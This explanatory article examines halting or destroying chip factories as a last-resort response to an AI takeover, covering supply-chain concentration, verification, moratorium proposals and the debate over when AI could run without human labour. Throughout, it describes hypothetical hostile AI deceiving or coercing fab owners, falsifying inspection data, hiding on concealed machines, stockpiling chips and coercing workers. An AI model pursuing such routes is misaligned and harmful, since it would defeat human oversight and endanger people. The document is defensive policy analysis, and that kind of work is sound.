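# Shutting down or destroying chip factories as a last resort against an AI takeover

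## What would be stopped, and how AI depends on it

Shutting down chip factories is a proposed last resort against an AI takeover. Advanced AI models run on specialized processors that only a few companies can make. A government that suspected AI systems were taking power from people could order those companies to stop production, or could permanently disable their factories. Most writing on chip halts proposes them as a way to prevent dangerous AI from being built, rather than to stop AI that already exists and is out of control.

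Suppose a government's security services report that AI systems in several companies' data centers seem to be coordinating against their operators, though the evidence is only suggestive. Officials know where the chip factories are and who owns them. They want to know whether closing the factories would weaken those systems, and if so, when.

An AI takeover here means AI systems gaining control over the world's affairs against the will of the people they displace. This excludes a society that hands its decisions to machines and is content with the result. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list a very similar danger, which they call "loss of control", in which AI systems pursuing unintended goals could disempower humanity and might cause its extinction. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian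 nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

A takeover has a point of no return, after which people can no longer regain control, whether or not they have noticed. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) uses the phrase for the earlier moment when governments lose the ability to restrain AI development, and warns that it may be impossible to recognize. The warning applies at least as strongly to a takeover, because the AI systems might have reasons to hide how far it had gone.

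AI depends on chip factories because anyone who has a trained model can copy it over a network, but the chips that run it have to be manufactured. A model's weights, the numbers that fix its behavior, take up about a terabyte for the largest openly available models, by Barnett's figure. The weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and ordinary computers run them badly. AI chips, which are processors built for training and running AI models, are typically tens to thousands of times better at the work, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an end to the race toward superhuman AI.

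### From wafer to data center

The largest designers of AI chips are Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, estimates that their chips provide the large majority of the world's AI computing power. The four American firms do not manufacture their own AI chips. Google and Amazon also get outside help with design. According to Epoch AI, Google works with Broadcom on its TPUs, and Amazon works with Marvell and Alchip on its Trainium chips.

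The finished design goes to a fab, a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers. There, lithography machines print circuit patterns onto the wafers with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds all the machines that use it. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. ASML itself depends heavily on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, and heise online's *Lithography systems* (2026) gives this as a reason why ASML can raise output only gradually.

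Making chips takes hundreds of steps, and printing is only one kind. The fab works layer by layer, depositing material, patterning it and etching part of it away. Each wafer takes roughly three months to process. A finished 12-inch wafer yields dozens of usable AI dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing.

Nearly all leading AI chips are made in fabs owned by TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Counterpoint Research (2026) puts TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market at 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6 percent for Samsung and 5 percent for China's SMIC. Those shares cover old and simple chips as well as new ones. For the advanced production that AI chips need, analysts commonly put TSMC's share of world capacity at about 90 percent. Epoch AI uses a range of 85 to 95 percent because the usual figure may include an older generation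 of chips.

The die is useless for large models without fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy, and three firms make practically all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of the HBM market at 50 percent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33 and Micron's at 18. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

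Packaging joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor die and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Nearly every high-end AI chip uses this process. Epoch AI assumes that a finished chip is sold about ten weeks after its logic wafer is completed, with a plausible range of 8 to 14 weeks. Including the time in the fab, a chip takes over five months to get from bare wafer to customer.

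Contract manufacturers then build the chips into servers and racks. Foxconn, the largest of them, had nearly 40 percent of the AI server market in early 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Foxconn Eyes ‘High Double-Digit’ AI Server Growth; Focus on Production Capacity* (2026). Wistron and Quanta are the other big Taiwanese builders. Other firms sell servers under their own brands, and none of them dominates. Across servers of all kinds, Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) give Dell 13.4 percent of revenue, Supermicro 6.1 percent and Lenovo 5.1 percent. A government acting at this step would have to deal with many more companies than it would at the fab.

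Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated, though less so than their production. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### Five measures that go by one name

"Shutting down the fabs" can refer to any of five measures, which differ in what they stop and in what they leave running.

| Measure | What stops | What goes on |
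|---|---|---|
| Halting AI chips only | Output of processors built for AI | The same fabs' work for phones, PCs and network equipment |
| Halting all advanced chips | All output from leading-edge fabs | Older fabs that make simpler chips |
| Withholding machines, materials and servicing | Deliveries to fabs and visits by suppliers' engineers | Production, until supplies run out or machines fail |
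| Destroying fabs | All output, until somebody rebuilds the plants | Any fab left standing |
| Cutting off servers and spare parts | Deliveries to data centers | Chip production, and data centers until their equipment fails |

In the top two rows, chip production stops but the fabs stay intact. How much the two rows differ depends on how much of a fab's work is for AI, which varies widely along the supply chain. Epoch AI found that the four big American designers took about 11 percent of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, but over 90 percent of HBM and CoWoS packaging by value in 2025. Its components explorer gives a lower share for packaging, 80 to 85 percent, after TSMC expanded. On those figures, a government could stop AI chips at the memory and packaging lines without stopping almost nine-tenths of leading-edge wafer production. However, the gap is closing. Nvidia's next generation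 moves to a newer manufacturing process, and Epoch AI expects AI to take a larger share of advanced wafers.

Stopping only AI chip production is cheaper than closing fabs entirely, but harder to verify. *If Anyone Builds It* holds that inspectors could feasibly check that a working fab makes only non-AI chips. Barnett and colleagues are slightly more cautious. They see no technical hurdle to verifying that a fab has closed, since satellites and electricity monitoring would show whether it was running, but they say that inspecting an open fab would take significant further effort. Both sources discuss prevention, and in a suspected takeover the difference would probably grow, because a plant that draws no power is easier to judge than one whose inspectors rely on computers to check designs and production records, which a hostile AI might tamper with.

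A supplier or its government can withhold supplies from a fab without the owner's consent. Barnett and colleagues mention restricting lithography machines and silicon wafers. Servicing could also be withheld, since fabs continue to depend on the manufacturer long after they buy a machine. ASML reported €8.2 billion in 2025 from servicing and upgrading machines already in the field, a quarter of its total sales of €32.7 billion. That figure includes optional upgrades as well as essential repairs, so it does not show how long a fab could manage alone. Withholding supplies is probably the least suited of the five measures to an emergency, because the fab keeps producing until the shortages take effect.

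Fab destruction means putting fabs permanently out of use, so that they must be rebuilt. Its immediate effect on AI is the same as that of a production halt, since both stop the supply of new chips, but destruction is harder to undo. The owner of an idle fab can restart it if the alarm proves false, but AI systems could also deceive or coerce the owner into restarting it. Destruction prevents a restart in either case. Whether that is an advantage depends on how sure the government is of its suspicion and how far it trusts itself and others to keep a halt in place.

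Unlike the other four measures, cutting off servers and spare parts acts on data centers rather than fabs. It keeps finished chips from being installed and denies running machines replacement processors, power supplies, cooling pumps and network gear. It is also the only one of the five that could reduce existing computing power, though no faster than equipment breaks.

Closing chip factories would not switch off any AI that is already running. The direct way to do that is to cut power to the data center, which stops the AI inside it at once. Barnett and colleagues treat emergency shutdown separately from their longer-term plans. They judge it technically fairly straightforward while the AI stays inside data centers, and much harder, perhaps infeasible, once it has spread to personal computers. The measures they single out for such an emergency involve locating chips, controlling what runs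 on them and keeping models from spreading, not halting chip manufacturing. Their proposed "Chip Production Moratorium" is meant as prevention. It is based on the idea that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and they say its effectiveness depends on how soon governments enact it. Anyone who recommends closing fabs in response to a takeover therefore has to explain what it would add to cutting the power, or what it would achieve if people could no longer do so.

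### Stock and flow

The explanation has to begin from simple bookkeeping. Call all the AI chips already made and in working order the installed stock. Over a year the stock gains whatever the fabs add and loses whatever breaks:

stock next year = stock this year × (1 − failure rate) + new chips

The failure rate is the share of working chips that permanently stop working each year. Halting production or destroying fabs would set the last term, new chips, to zero, but wouldn't change the first term, the chips already working. AI systems would therefore have the same computing power immediately after every fab in the world closed as they had before.

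Data centers would keep gaining chips for a while after production stopped, because many are already in the pipeline. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, valued at manufacturing cost, including $8.8 billion of finished products and $8.8 billion of work in process. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of the total to data-center chips and assumes that most of the unfinished ones had already reached the packaging stage. If a halt closed the fabs but not the packaging lines and warehouses, deliveries would continue for weeks or months. Chips also take time to start running in a data center after they are sold.

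AI chips differ widely in computing power, so the stock is usually counted in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip introduced in 2022. To convert another chip, its peak rate of 8-bit operations, the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, is divided by the H100's, so a chip twice as fast on this measure counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock had tripled over the preceding year.

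Converting chips to H100-equivalents compares their peak arithmetic speed and ignores memory size, memory speed and software quality. Epoch AI cautions that the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit. Running a finished model often depends more on how fast memory can supply data. Because a takeover would involve AI systems that already run, a total in H100-equivalents is a rougher guide to their resources than to anyone's ability to train the next model.

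If a halt in chip production removes none of the existing chips, it can help only by preventing growth in the stock and letting those chips gradually wear out. People disagree about how much that would help. Supporters of a halt argue that chips are a scarce input with few sources, so stopping production would cap a hostile AI's resources and give people time. A related view is that AI systems would need human-run factories until late in a takeover, so people would keep real leverage over them well after the trouble began. Others reject both views, arguing that a halt would come too late because the chips already installed would be enough. Barnett points out in his work on prevention that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. The value of a halt therefore depends on how fast existing hardware would wear out, how long production would stay stopped,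 what the halt would cost, and who would have to agree to it.

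## The case for stopping chip production

People proposed limiting AI's access to chips well before AI could do much. Around 2009 Anthony Berglas, an early writer on the dangers of AI, called for a legal ban on making faster processors. Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law*, an online essay mostly from 2012, quotes his reasoning. Berglas thought a small team of clever programmers anywhere might take the last step to artificial intelligence, but that nobody could build an advanced processor in a garage, because that takes large investments, many kinds of specialist and extremely precise machinery. He argued that a ban would "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power" even if nobody could stop the spread of ideas.

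Berglas compared chips with nuclear fuel. Building an atomic bomb is relatively easy for anyone who has enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but making these materials is much harder, so governments control them. His ban would have limited the speed of chips but not the number anyone could make. That is a serious gap today, because AI companies get their computing power by linking very large numbers of chips. According to a note in Gwern's essay, Berglas later told the researchers Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent human-level AI. The note doesn't include his reasons.

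### Few plants, and hard to hide

Gwern, as Branwen is usually known, independently identified the same weak point and worked it out in more detail. He wanted to know whether anyone could slow Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and faster processors, because slower hardware would make it more likely that an AI designed from scratch arrived before a human brain copied into software. Copying a brain would take enormous computing power, while a designed AI might need much less. Gwern did not argue that slowing hardware would be good, but he concluded that states could do it.

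His case begins with the rising cost of fabs. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998. By 2012, TSMC was spending more than $9 billion on one plant and planning another at over $26 billion, roughly the cost of the Manhattan Project in 2012 dollars. As costs rose, companies dropped out. Twenty manufacturers could make 130-nanometer chips, but only five could make the 22- and 20-nanometer chips that were the most advanced in 2012.

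Gwern doubts that factory owners would respond to regulation by scattering production among many small plants. The industry is concentrated because large plants make chips much more cheaply, so breaking them up would raise prices and slow progress, which is the regulator's goal. He also thinks a competitive secret fab would be very hard to build because it would be large, need special construction, and use a lot of water and electricity. Illegal drug laboratories survive because the chemistry is old and simple, and most counterfeit electronics come from legitimate factories. His closest comparison is nuclear weapons, which experts once thought would inevitably spread to many countries. Yet 67 years after Hiroshima he counted only eight nuclear powers, and the newer ones had crude bombs. He infers that governments can suppress a technology most easily at its leading edge.

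The plants also had to be within some government's reach. In 2012 every leading fab was in the United States or an allied country, but Gwern warned that this would end if China caught up, and he thought China was unlikely to join any agreement to restrict chipmaking. China's chipmaking is still small next to TSMC's, but SMIC and Huawei have already weakened his premise.

Gwern argues that private groups should not attempt what he thinks states could do. He thinks violence by such groups would be futile because owners can protect a large, isolated plant for a trivial share of its cost, and a first incident would prompt all of them to do so. Even a successful attack would cause a delay of years rather than decades, because the industry would rebuild elsewhere. He also argues that when many people estimate the same uncertain danger, those who feel driven to violence will tend to have the highest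 estimates, which are usually the most mistaken. Writers on ethics call this the unilateralist's curse. Gwern concludes that anyone seriously worried about AI would be foolish to choose terrorism.

Gwern doesn't expect states to use force either. In the late 1940s the United States was the only nuclear power, and it expected the Soviet Union to need another five to ten years to build a bomb. Some Americans proposed a preventive strike, an ultimatum or a world government with sole control of the bomb. The United States did none of these and entered an arms race. Since the case for acting then was clearer in every way than any case for attacking chip fabs, Gwern predicts with "~100% confidence" that no state will ever launch a conventional military attack on fabs to delay AI.

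One historical episode is weak evidence for a near-certain prediction. Some strategists have since proposed that states deter one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage, which at least shows that the idea has moved closer to official thinking. The prediction also does not address whether a government might close or buy out plants on its own territory, or what a government might do if it believes a takeover is already under way. Such a government would be trying to survive rather than to delay a future technology.

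### "Burn all GPUs"

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that the first group to build a very powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single step big enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI a few months or years later. His usual example was "burn all GPUs" (the graphics processors from which Nvidia's AI chips descend), and he imagined an AI directing tiny machines to hunt them down everywhere. The example is the best-known phrase in this debate and is often mistaken for a proposal.

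Yudkowsky's example of an act that could prevent an AI disaster was destroying all the world's GPUs, which, unlike closing factories, would also remove the chips already in use. He wrote that he did not advocate this. He called it a mild overestimate of how much power such an act would take, and used it to test other people's plans. He thought that a proposed method of making AI safe would not prevent disaster if it could not produce a system capable of something on that scale. *AGI Ruin* argues that even if every powerful actor held back, weaker ones would build dangerous AI later, unless both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide.

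### The Chip Production Moratorium

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues developed the idea into a policy, the Chip Production Moratorium, which would pause the production of new AI chips worldwide. Forecasts available to them predicted that computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and they expect near-term AI progress to depend on that growth. The chips behind it come from a few dozen highly advanced fabs, so shutting those fabs down would stop one of the main causes of progress.

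Supporters of a moratorium on chip production argue that it avoids the hardest problem in AI treaties, which is finding out what the other side's computers are doing. Limits on training require this, but under a moratorium rival states would only need to check that no new cutting-edge chips appear, which they could do for themselves.

Barnett and colleagues add that one state might be able to impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, because chip production is so expensive, large and fragile. They expect this possibility to push rivals towards an agreement. They don't say what acting alone would involve. A government could use the law to close fabs or essential suppliers on its own soil, or to withhold their products. Abroad, it would need pressure or force, and would face the reluctance that Gwern describes.

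Their boldest claim is that stopping chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips and on research, though they say such controls would help. They give no calculation to support this. The closest is an estimate in *If Anyone Builds It* that even a technologically advanced country would probably need over a decade to copy the chip supply chain. That estimate covers how long a country might need to get around a halt, but not how far AI could advance on the chips already in place.

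A rough calculation suggests that "decades" is too optimistic if research continues. Later in 2025 the same three researchers, with Brian Abeyta, drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. Epoch AI's figures have the stock of chips also tripling in a year. If the two gains multiply, effective computing power grows about ninefold a year:

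3 (more chips) × 3 (better algorithms) = 9

If chip production stopped, only the gain from algorithms would remain, and growth would fall from ninefold to threefold a year. Progress would then run at half speed, because two years of threefold growth equal one year of ninefold growth. Dangerous AI that was three years away would be six years away. The halt would add two decades only if dangerous AI were already two decades away.

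The true delay could be longer, because old chips would fail and researchers need chips for their experiments, so a hardware freeze would probably slow progress on algorithms as well. It could also be shorter, because research sometimes advances suddenly. The treaty's drafters cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. They now hold that limiting only hardware or only algorithms would let AI improve through the other, and their draft bans some research. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier suggestion that stopping chip production might be enough.

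The draft treaty also treats a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback, in case monitoring and the prevention of smuggling prove infeasible. Otherwise, production would continue under inspection and would halt only at plants that inspectors could not adequately monitor. The treaty's governing council could cap yearly output so that no country built up the capacity for a sudden push in AI development. Scher and colleagues prefer inspected production because the chips would be valuable for safe uses. That preference is reasonable in the world they were planning for, where governments still control their AI.

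Others still argue for the stronger version. Itay Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, argues that safety work at the leading companies gains little time, because freely downloadable models reach the same level of ability three to fifteen months later. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. He concludes that only a limit on chips would bind everyone, but concedes that the halt would cost trillions of dollars and leave existing clusters able to train new models. The AI researcher David Krueger (2026), in *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute*, proposes removing the existing chips too. Governments would buy out the companies, pay people to hand in stray chips, and monitor former chip engineers to make sure none started again in secret. He says consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years.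 Krueger's plan is more complete and better suited to a takeover, since it reduces the computing power a hostile AI could use, but it needs far more cooperation.

### Checking that a fab is idle

The main argument advocates make for a halt is that rivals could verify it from satellite images and electricity use. They would only need to tell whether a closed fab was operating. Data centers are harder to check because the task they are doing also matters. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that outside measurements such as power use could reveal that task if a state were trying to cheat. Stronger methods, such as rerunning part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, need equipment that does not yet exist.

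How much this advantage is worth depends on how easily a state could hide a data center. Knaan Harpaz thinks it is easy, while *If Anyone Builds It* argues that satellites and power lines would reveal any site big enough to train a leading model. These claims are partly about data centers of different sizes. Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A leading model can run on a cluster small enough to hide, but making its chips requires a plant too large to hide.

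Governments have monitored closed weapons plants before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could inspect former production sites for thirteen years. They could guard the perimeter and gates around the clock, and could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. Scher and colleagues warn that chips are harder to police than missiles because nobody can tell what a chip does by looking at it. That matters less at a closed fab, since no finished wafers should be leaving. Guards at the gate are also useful in a suspected takeover because an AI that can falsify data still has trouble deceiving a person who looks inside a truck.

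A shutdown is probably easiest to verify when the owner has abandoned the fab. A fab that is meant to restart may have to keep filtering the air in its clean rooms, in which case it would still draw power. Inspectors would have to distinguish standby from secret production, which takes people on site as well as satellites. So a production halt is more reversible than destroying fabs, but likely to be somewhat harder to verify.

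### If the AI already exists

All of these plans aim to prevent dangerous AI from being built. Barnett and colleagues also describe a plan in case that fails, called Last-minute Wake-up, for a situation where governments have done little until AI is very advanced and has already caused substantial harm. Governments would first deal with the immediate emergency, then bring the world's AI chips under monitoring, either switching them off or permitting only approved work. They would then strictly limit training, ban some research, and tighten security to keep the most capable models from spreading. If existing models were dangerous, governments would also limit running them.

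A table in the paper grades how much each plan depends on each of 35 measures. The moratorium requires fabs to shut down verifiably. Last-minute Wake-up hardly depends on measures aimed at fabs and relies most on finding chips and controlling what they do. Barnett and colleagues' general explanation is that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, measures against training become less relevant and governments have to concentrate on what is already running.

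The paper's appendix on emergency shutdown is even more telling, because it leaves out chip manufacturing. It suggests tracing a rogue AI to the machines it runs on, making cloud companies and online banks check that their customers are real people, and using circuit breakers for stock markets and supply chains. For an AI that has spread beyond data centers, it raises the possibility of switching off parts of the electrical grid. Chip factories were probably left out because closing them would do nothing in the hours or days that an emergency plan covers, not because the idea was too drastic for a plan that considers blackouts. However, the list is only a first attempt, and earlier that year *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) had listed the right emergency response among the questions that researchers still needed to answer.

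A halt in chip production would still prevent growth in computing power when the aim is to stop an AI takeover. If computing power would otherwise grow tenfold in two years, as forecast, a two-year halt would leave AI systems with about a tenth of what they would have had, ignoring breakdowns and chips already on their way to data centers. That could matter a great deal if the hostile AI were still too weak to win and needed more hardware to do more things at once or to train a stronger successor, but it would matter little if the AI already had enough. The halt would also deny new chips to anyone using trustworthy AI systems to find and contain the hostile ones.

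The stronger remaining argument is that working fabs would replace any chips that governments destroyed. Suppose governments cut the power and then destroyed nine-tenths of the world's AI chips, but some AI systems survived on hidden machines. The stock of chips tripled in the year to January 2026, so that year's new chips made up two-thirds of it. Fabs working at that rate would replace the destroyed chips in about sixteen months, or sooner if output kept rising. The surviving systems, or people working for them, could try to buy, steal or commandeer the replacements. Closing the fabs would prevent those replacements from being made. Scher and colleagues apply similar logic when they restrict chipmaking machines more tightly than chips, because a factory can go on producing chips for many years, while each chip matters for a few.

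The choice between halting production and destroying fabs matters most when a hostile AI is trying to recover from losses. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary AI infrastructure if governments had decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain. Leaving fabs intact would not ensure such a long delay. The argument from recovery also assumes that people have already shut down most of the hostile AI by other means. If they cannot, the AI has no losses to replace, and a halt can only limit its growth.

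## The case that AI would need human-run factories until late in a takeover

A broader argument than the one from recovery holds that even an AI nobody could switch off would go on needing people, because people make and repair the machines it runs on. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. AI runs on hardware that fails, including chips and the power and cooling equipment around them.
2. Replacing that hardware takes the work of a very large number of people in many countries.
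3. AI systems cannot yet do that work without them.
4. Those people, or their governments, could refuse to do it.
5. Therefore, until AI systems can do the work themselves, people hold a veto over their survival.

If the first three steps are true, an AI that killed everyone today would eventually stop running too. The veto and a production halt also depend on people being able to refuse. Most of the published debate is about the hardware and the work.

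*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, responds to Yudkowsky's claim in *AGI Ruin* that losing to a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. TAI stands for transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The essay argues that both sides can lose a conflict. People run the power plants and make the parts that keep the grid going. The essay estimates that graphics processors last about five to seven years. Much of the knowledge needed to make new ones is in engineers' heads and is passed on through apprenticeship, and other organizations have found it hard to copy.

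AI Impacts grants that a very capable AI might work all this out alone, but replies that the AI couldn't be sure without trying, so killing its suppliers first would mean risking its future on skills it had never used. It could practice beforehand, but people would find that much easier to spot than a lie about its goals. It could also enslave or persuade the skilled workers until it had learned from them. AI Impacts replies that it would need all the relevant people, spread across the world, which is much harder than winning over a chosen few. Finally, the AI might not care about surviving. But the usual reasons for expecting an AI to kill everyone assume that it has long-term goals, which it would have to survive to pursue. AI Impacts acknowledges, however, that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do the same.

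The reply about practice is weaker now because chipmakers want AI to learn this work. In March 2026 Samsung described an AI system that manages its whole manufacturing process, diagnoses faulty equipment and starts the response by itself, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026). An AI that practiced chipmaking there would be doing its job, so nobody would have a reason to raise the alarm. A reader of the AI Impacts essay also complained that it never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. These include stockpiling spare chips and keeping the necessary workers alive.

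### Self-sufficient AI

AI would depend on human-run factories until it could do without people altogether. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, defines that point in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). AI would reach it when a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support it, could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

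The definition requires growth as well as survival. To survive, the AI systems would have to repair power lines, buildings and computers, presumably with robots. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient and fit more copies onto the same chips, but Cotra expects such gains to run out. After that they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips and build power stations. The definition also counts only work that people have actually handed over, so an AI that could run power stations would not be self-sufficient if people still ran them. Cotra expects the gap between what AI can do and what people have handed over to close within a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers will automate their own work as soon as they can.

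In January 2026, Cotra thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects it to take much longer. When he and Cotra debated the question later in 2026, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

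The veto would begin to weaken before AI became fully self-sufficient. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that if people stopped work in any major industry today, its output would fall to zero, however many machines it had. She uses "adequacy" for the first moment when machines can produce something by themselves, however badly. A complete withdrawal of human labor would stop AI production before that point but only slow it afterward.

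### Hands, repairs and know-how

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful, but they disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them, as it was with self-driving cars, so better AI would make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, because a human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply the right force to pick up something fragile. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that nobody has sensors good enough to record the signals a robot would need to learn from. Others reply that different sensors could make up for this, as lidar and radar do for cars.

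History gives Cotra some support here. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with simple split hooks. Binder (2026) concludes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a crude machine under intelligent control can do skilled work. Remote control made commercial sense only where a person could not go, but a hostile AI trying to survive might accept slow and expensive work. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

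His point about repair is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and break down within days. Lee gives the example of Starship, which makes small sidewalk delivery robots. Six years before the debate, he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee suspects the reasons are maintenance costs and thin profits. This is good evidence about how fast businesses adopt robots, but weaker evidence about a hostile AI, which would not need to make a profit. Such an AI would still have to start with whatever robots businesses had already built.

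Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate the trend if production of good-enough robots doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but not that reliability improves the same way. Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, but predicting when it would reach 99.99 percent proved very hard. Lee expects that for most tasks, companies will use simpler machines that do 95 to 99 percent of the job and pay a person to do the rest.

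Binder argues that the tasks left to people would hardly slow an automated economy. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. This is a sound argument about growth, but it holds only if the workers are willing. If they all refused to do the remaining task, production could stop as completely as if workers in every job had gone on strike. Workers could therefore still stop production after 95 percent of the work was automated, though a hostile AI would have fewer people to win over.

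The disagreement about know-how applies most directly to chips. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has written down, such as knowing which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on tacit knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that AI may become general enough to learn an unfamiliar job from textbooks and trial and error, doing it badly at first.

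Lee's case rests on intuition, since no such disappearance has ever happened. It is also about how fast human beginners would learn, and AI might learn faster. But it is useful for picturing a total refusal to work, because a hostile AI would be in much the same position if all its chip workers walked out as if they had died.

Both forecasts could also miss a way for AI to stop needing human-run factories with only a few robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. If Cotra is right, nobody could tell how much AI still depended on human-run factories by counting robots or visiting fabs.

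### How far automation has come

In the debate, Lee guessed that most routine work in fabs was already automatic and that people stayed mainly to fix the machines. Industry reports largely support this. Hirabara notes in *New Standards Initiatives Kicks Off in Japan TC Chapters* that fabs have moved toward fully automatic materials handling since they adopted 300-millimeter wafers. Maintenance is still largely manual. SEMI, the trade body for chipmaking suppliers, published a white paper on it in 2026. Shim reports in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* that more than 97 percent of the systems for moving components are not designed for robots.

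People in the industry expect automating maintenance to take years. Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry* describes a summer 2025 survey in which 79 representatives of companies including Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix estimated how long it would take. The average was 8.23 years, or late 2033, and about half said ten years. Maintenance crews still rely heavily on experience and record many tasks by hand, so much of the tacit knowledge that Lee describes is not yet in any database.

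Samsung aims to have fabs without workers by 2030. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem) reports that about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, have joined a platform that pools live data from Samsung's production lines and feeds it to an AI model. Suppliers can use the data to diagnose some faults that used to require a visit. This data is the kind of training material Cotra has in mind. In September Samsung set up a team to put robots into its fabs, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects their first job to be maintenance.

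A company's target is weaker evidence than a working plant, and the robots now in fabs do modest work. At a GlobalFoundries plant in Singapore, for example, a robot dog looks for unusual heat and recommends a fix (Subhani 2026, *Singapore key to US chipmaker GlobalFoundries' quest to equip humanoid robots*). Yet the eight-year estimate could be too long, because SEMI blames missing standards more than missing technology, and companies can agree on standards quickly when they want to. In November 2026, the memory makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron formed an alliance to standardize how factory robots charge (Uko 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*).

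A fab without workers would still depend on people elsewhere for spare parts, chemicals, wafers and new machines. Most of the companies that supply these have less reason than Samsung to automate. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will eventually do this scattered work, much as general-purpose language models took over many kinds of writing at once.

Cotra said she would watch whether Google DeepMind's general-purpose robotics kept improving, and it has. In July 2026 the company released a model that could control a whole humanoid body, although *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) found that dexterity still lagged. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents better dexterity and reliability as the main advances of the model's successor, released in November. Lee wanted to watch the number of humanoid robots, their cost and how easily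 people could repair them.

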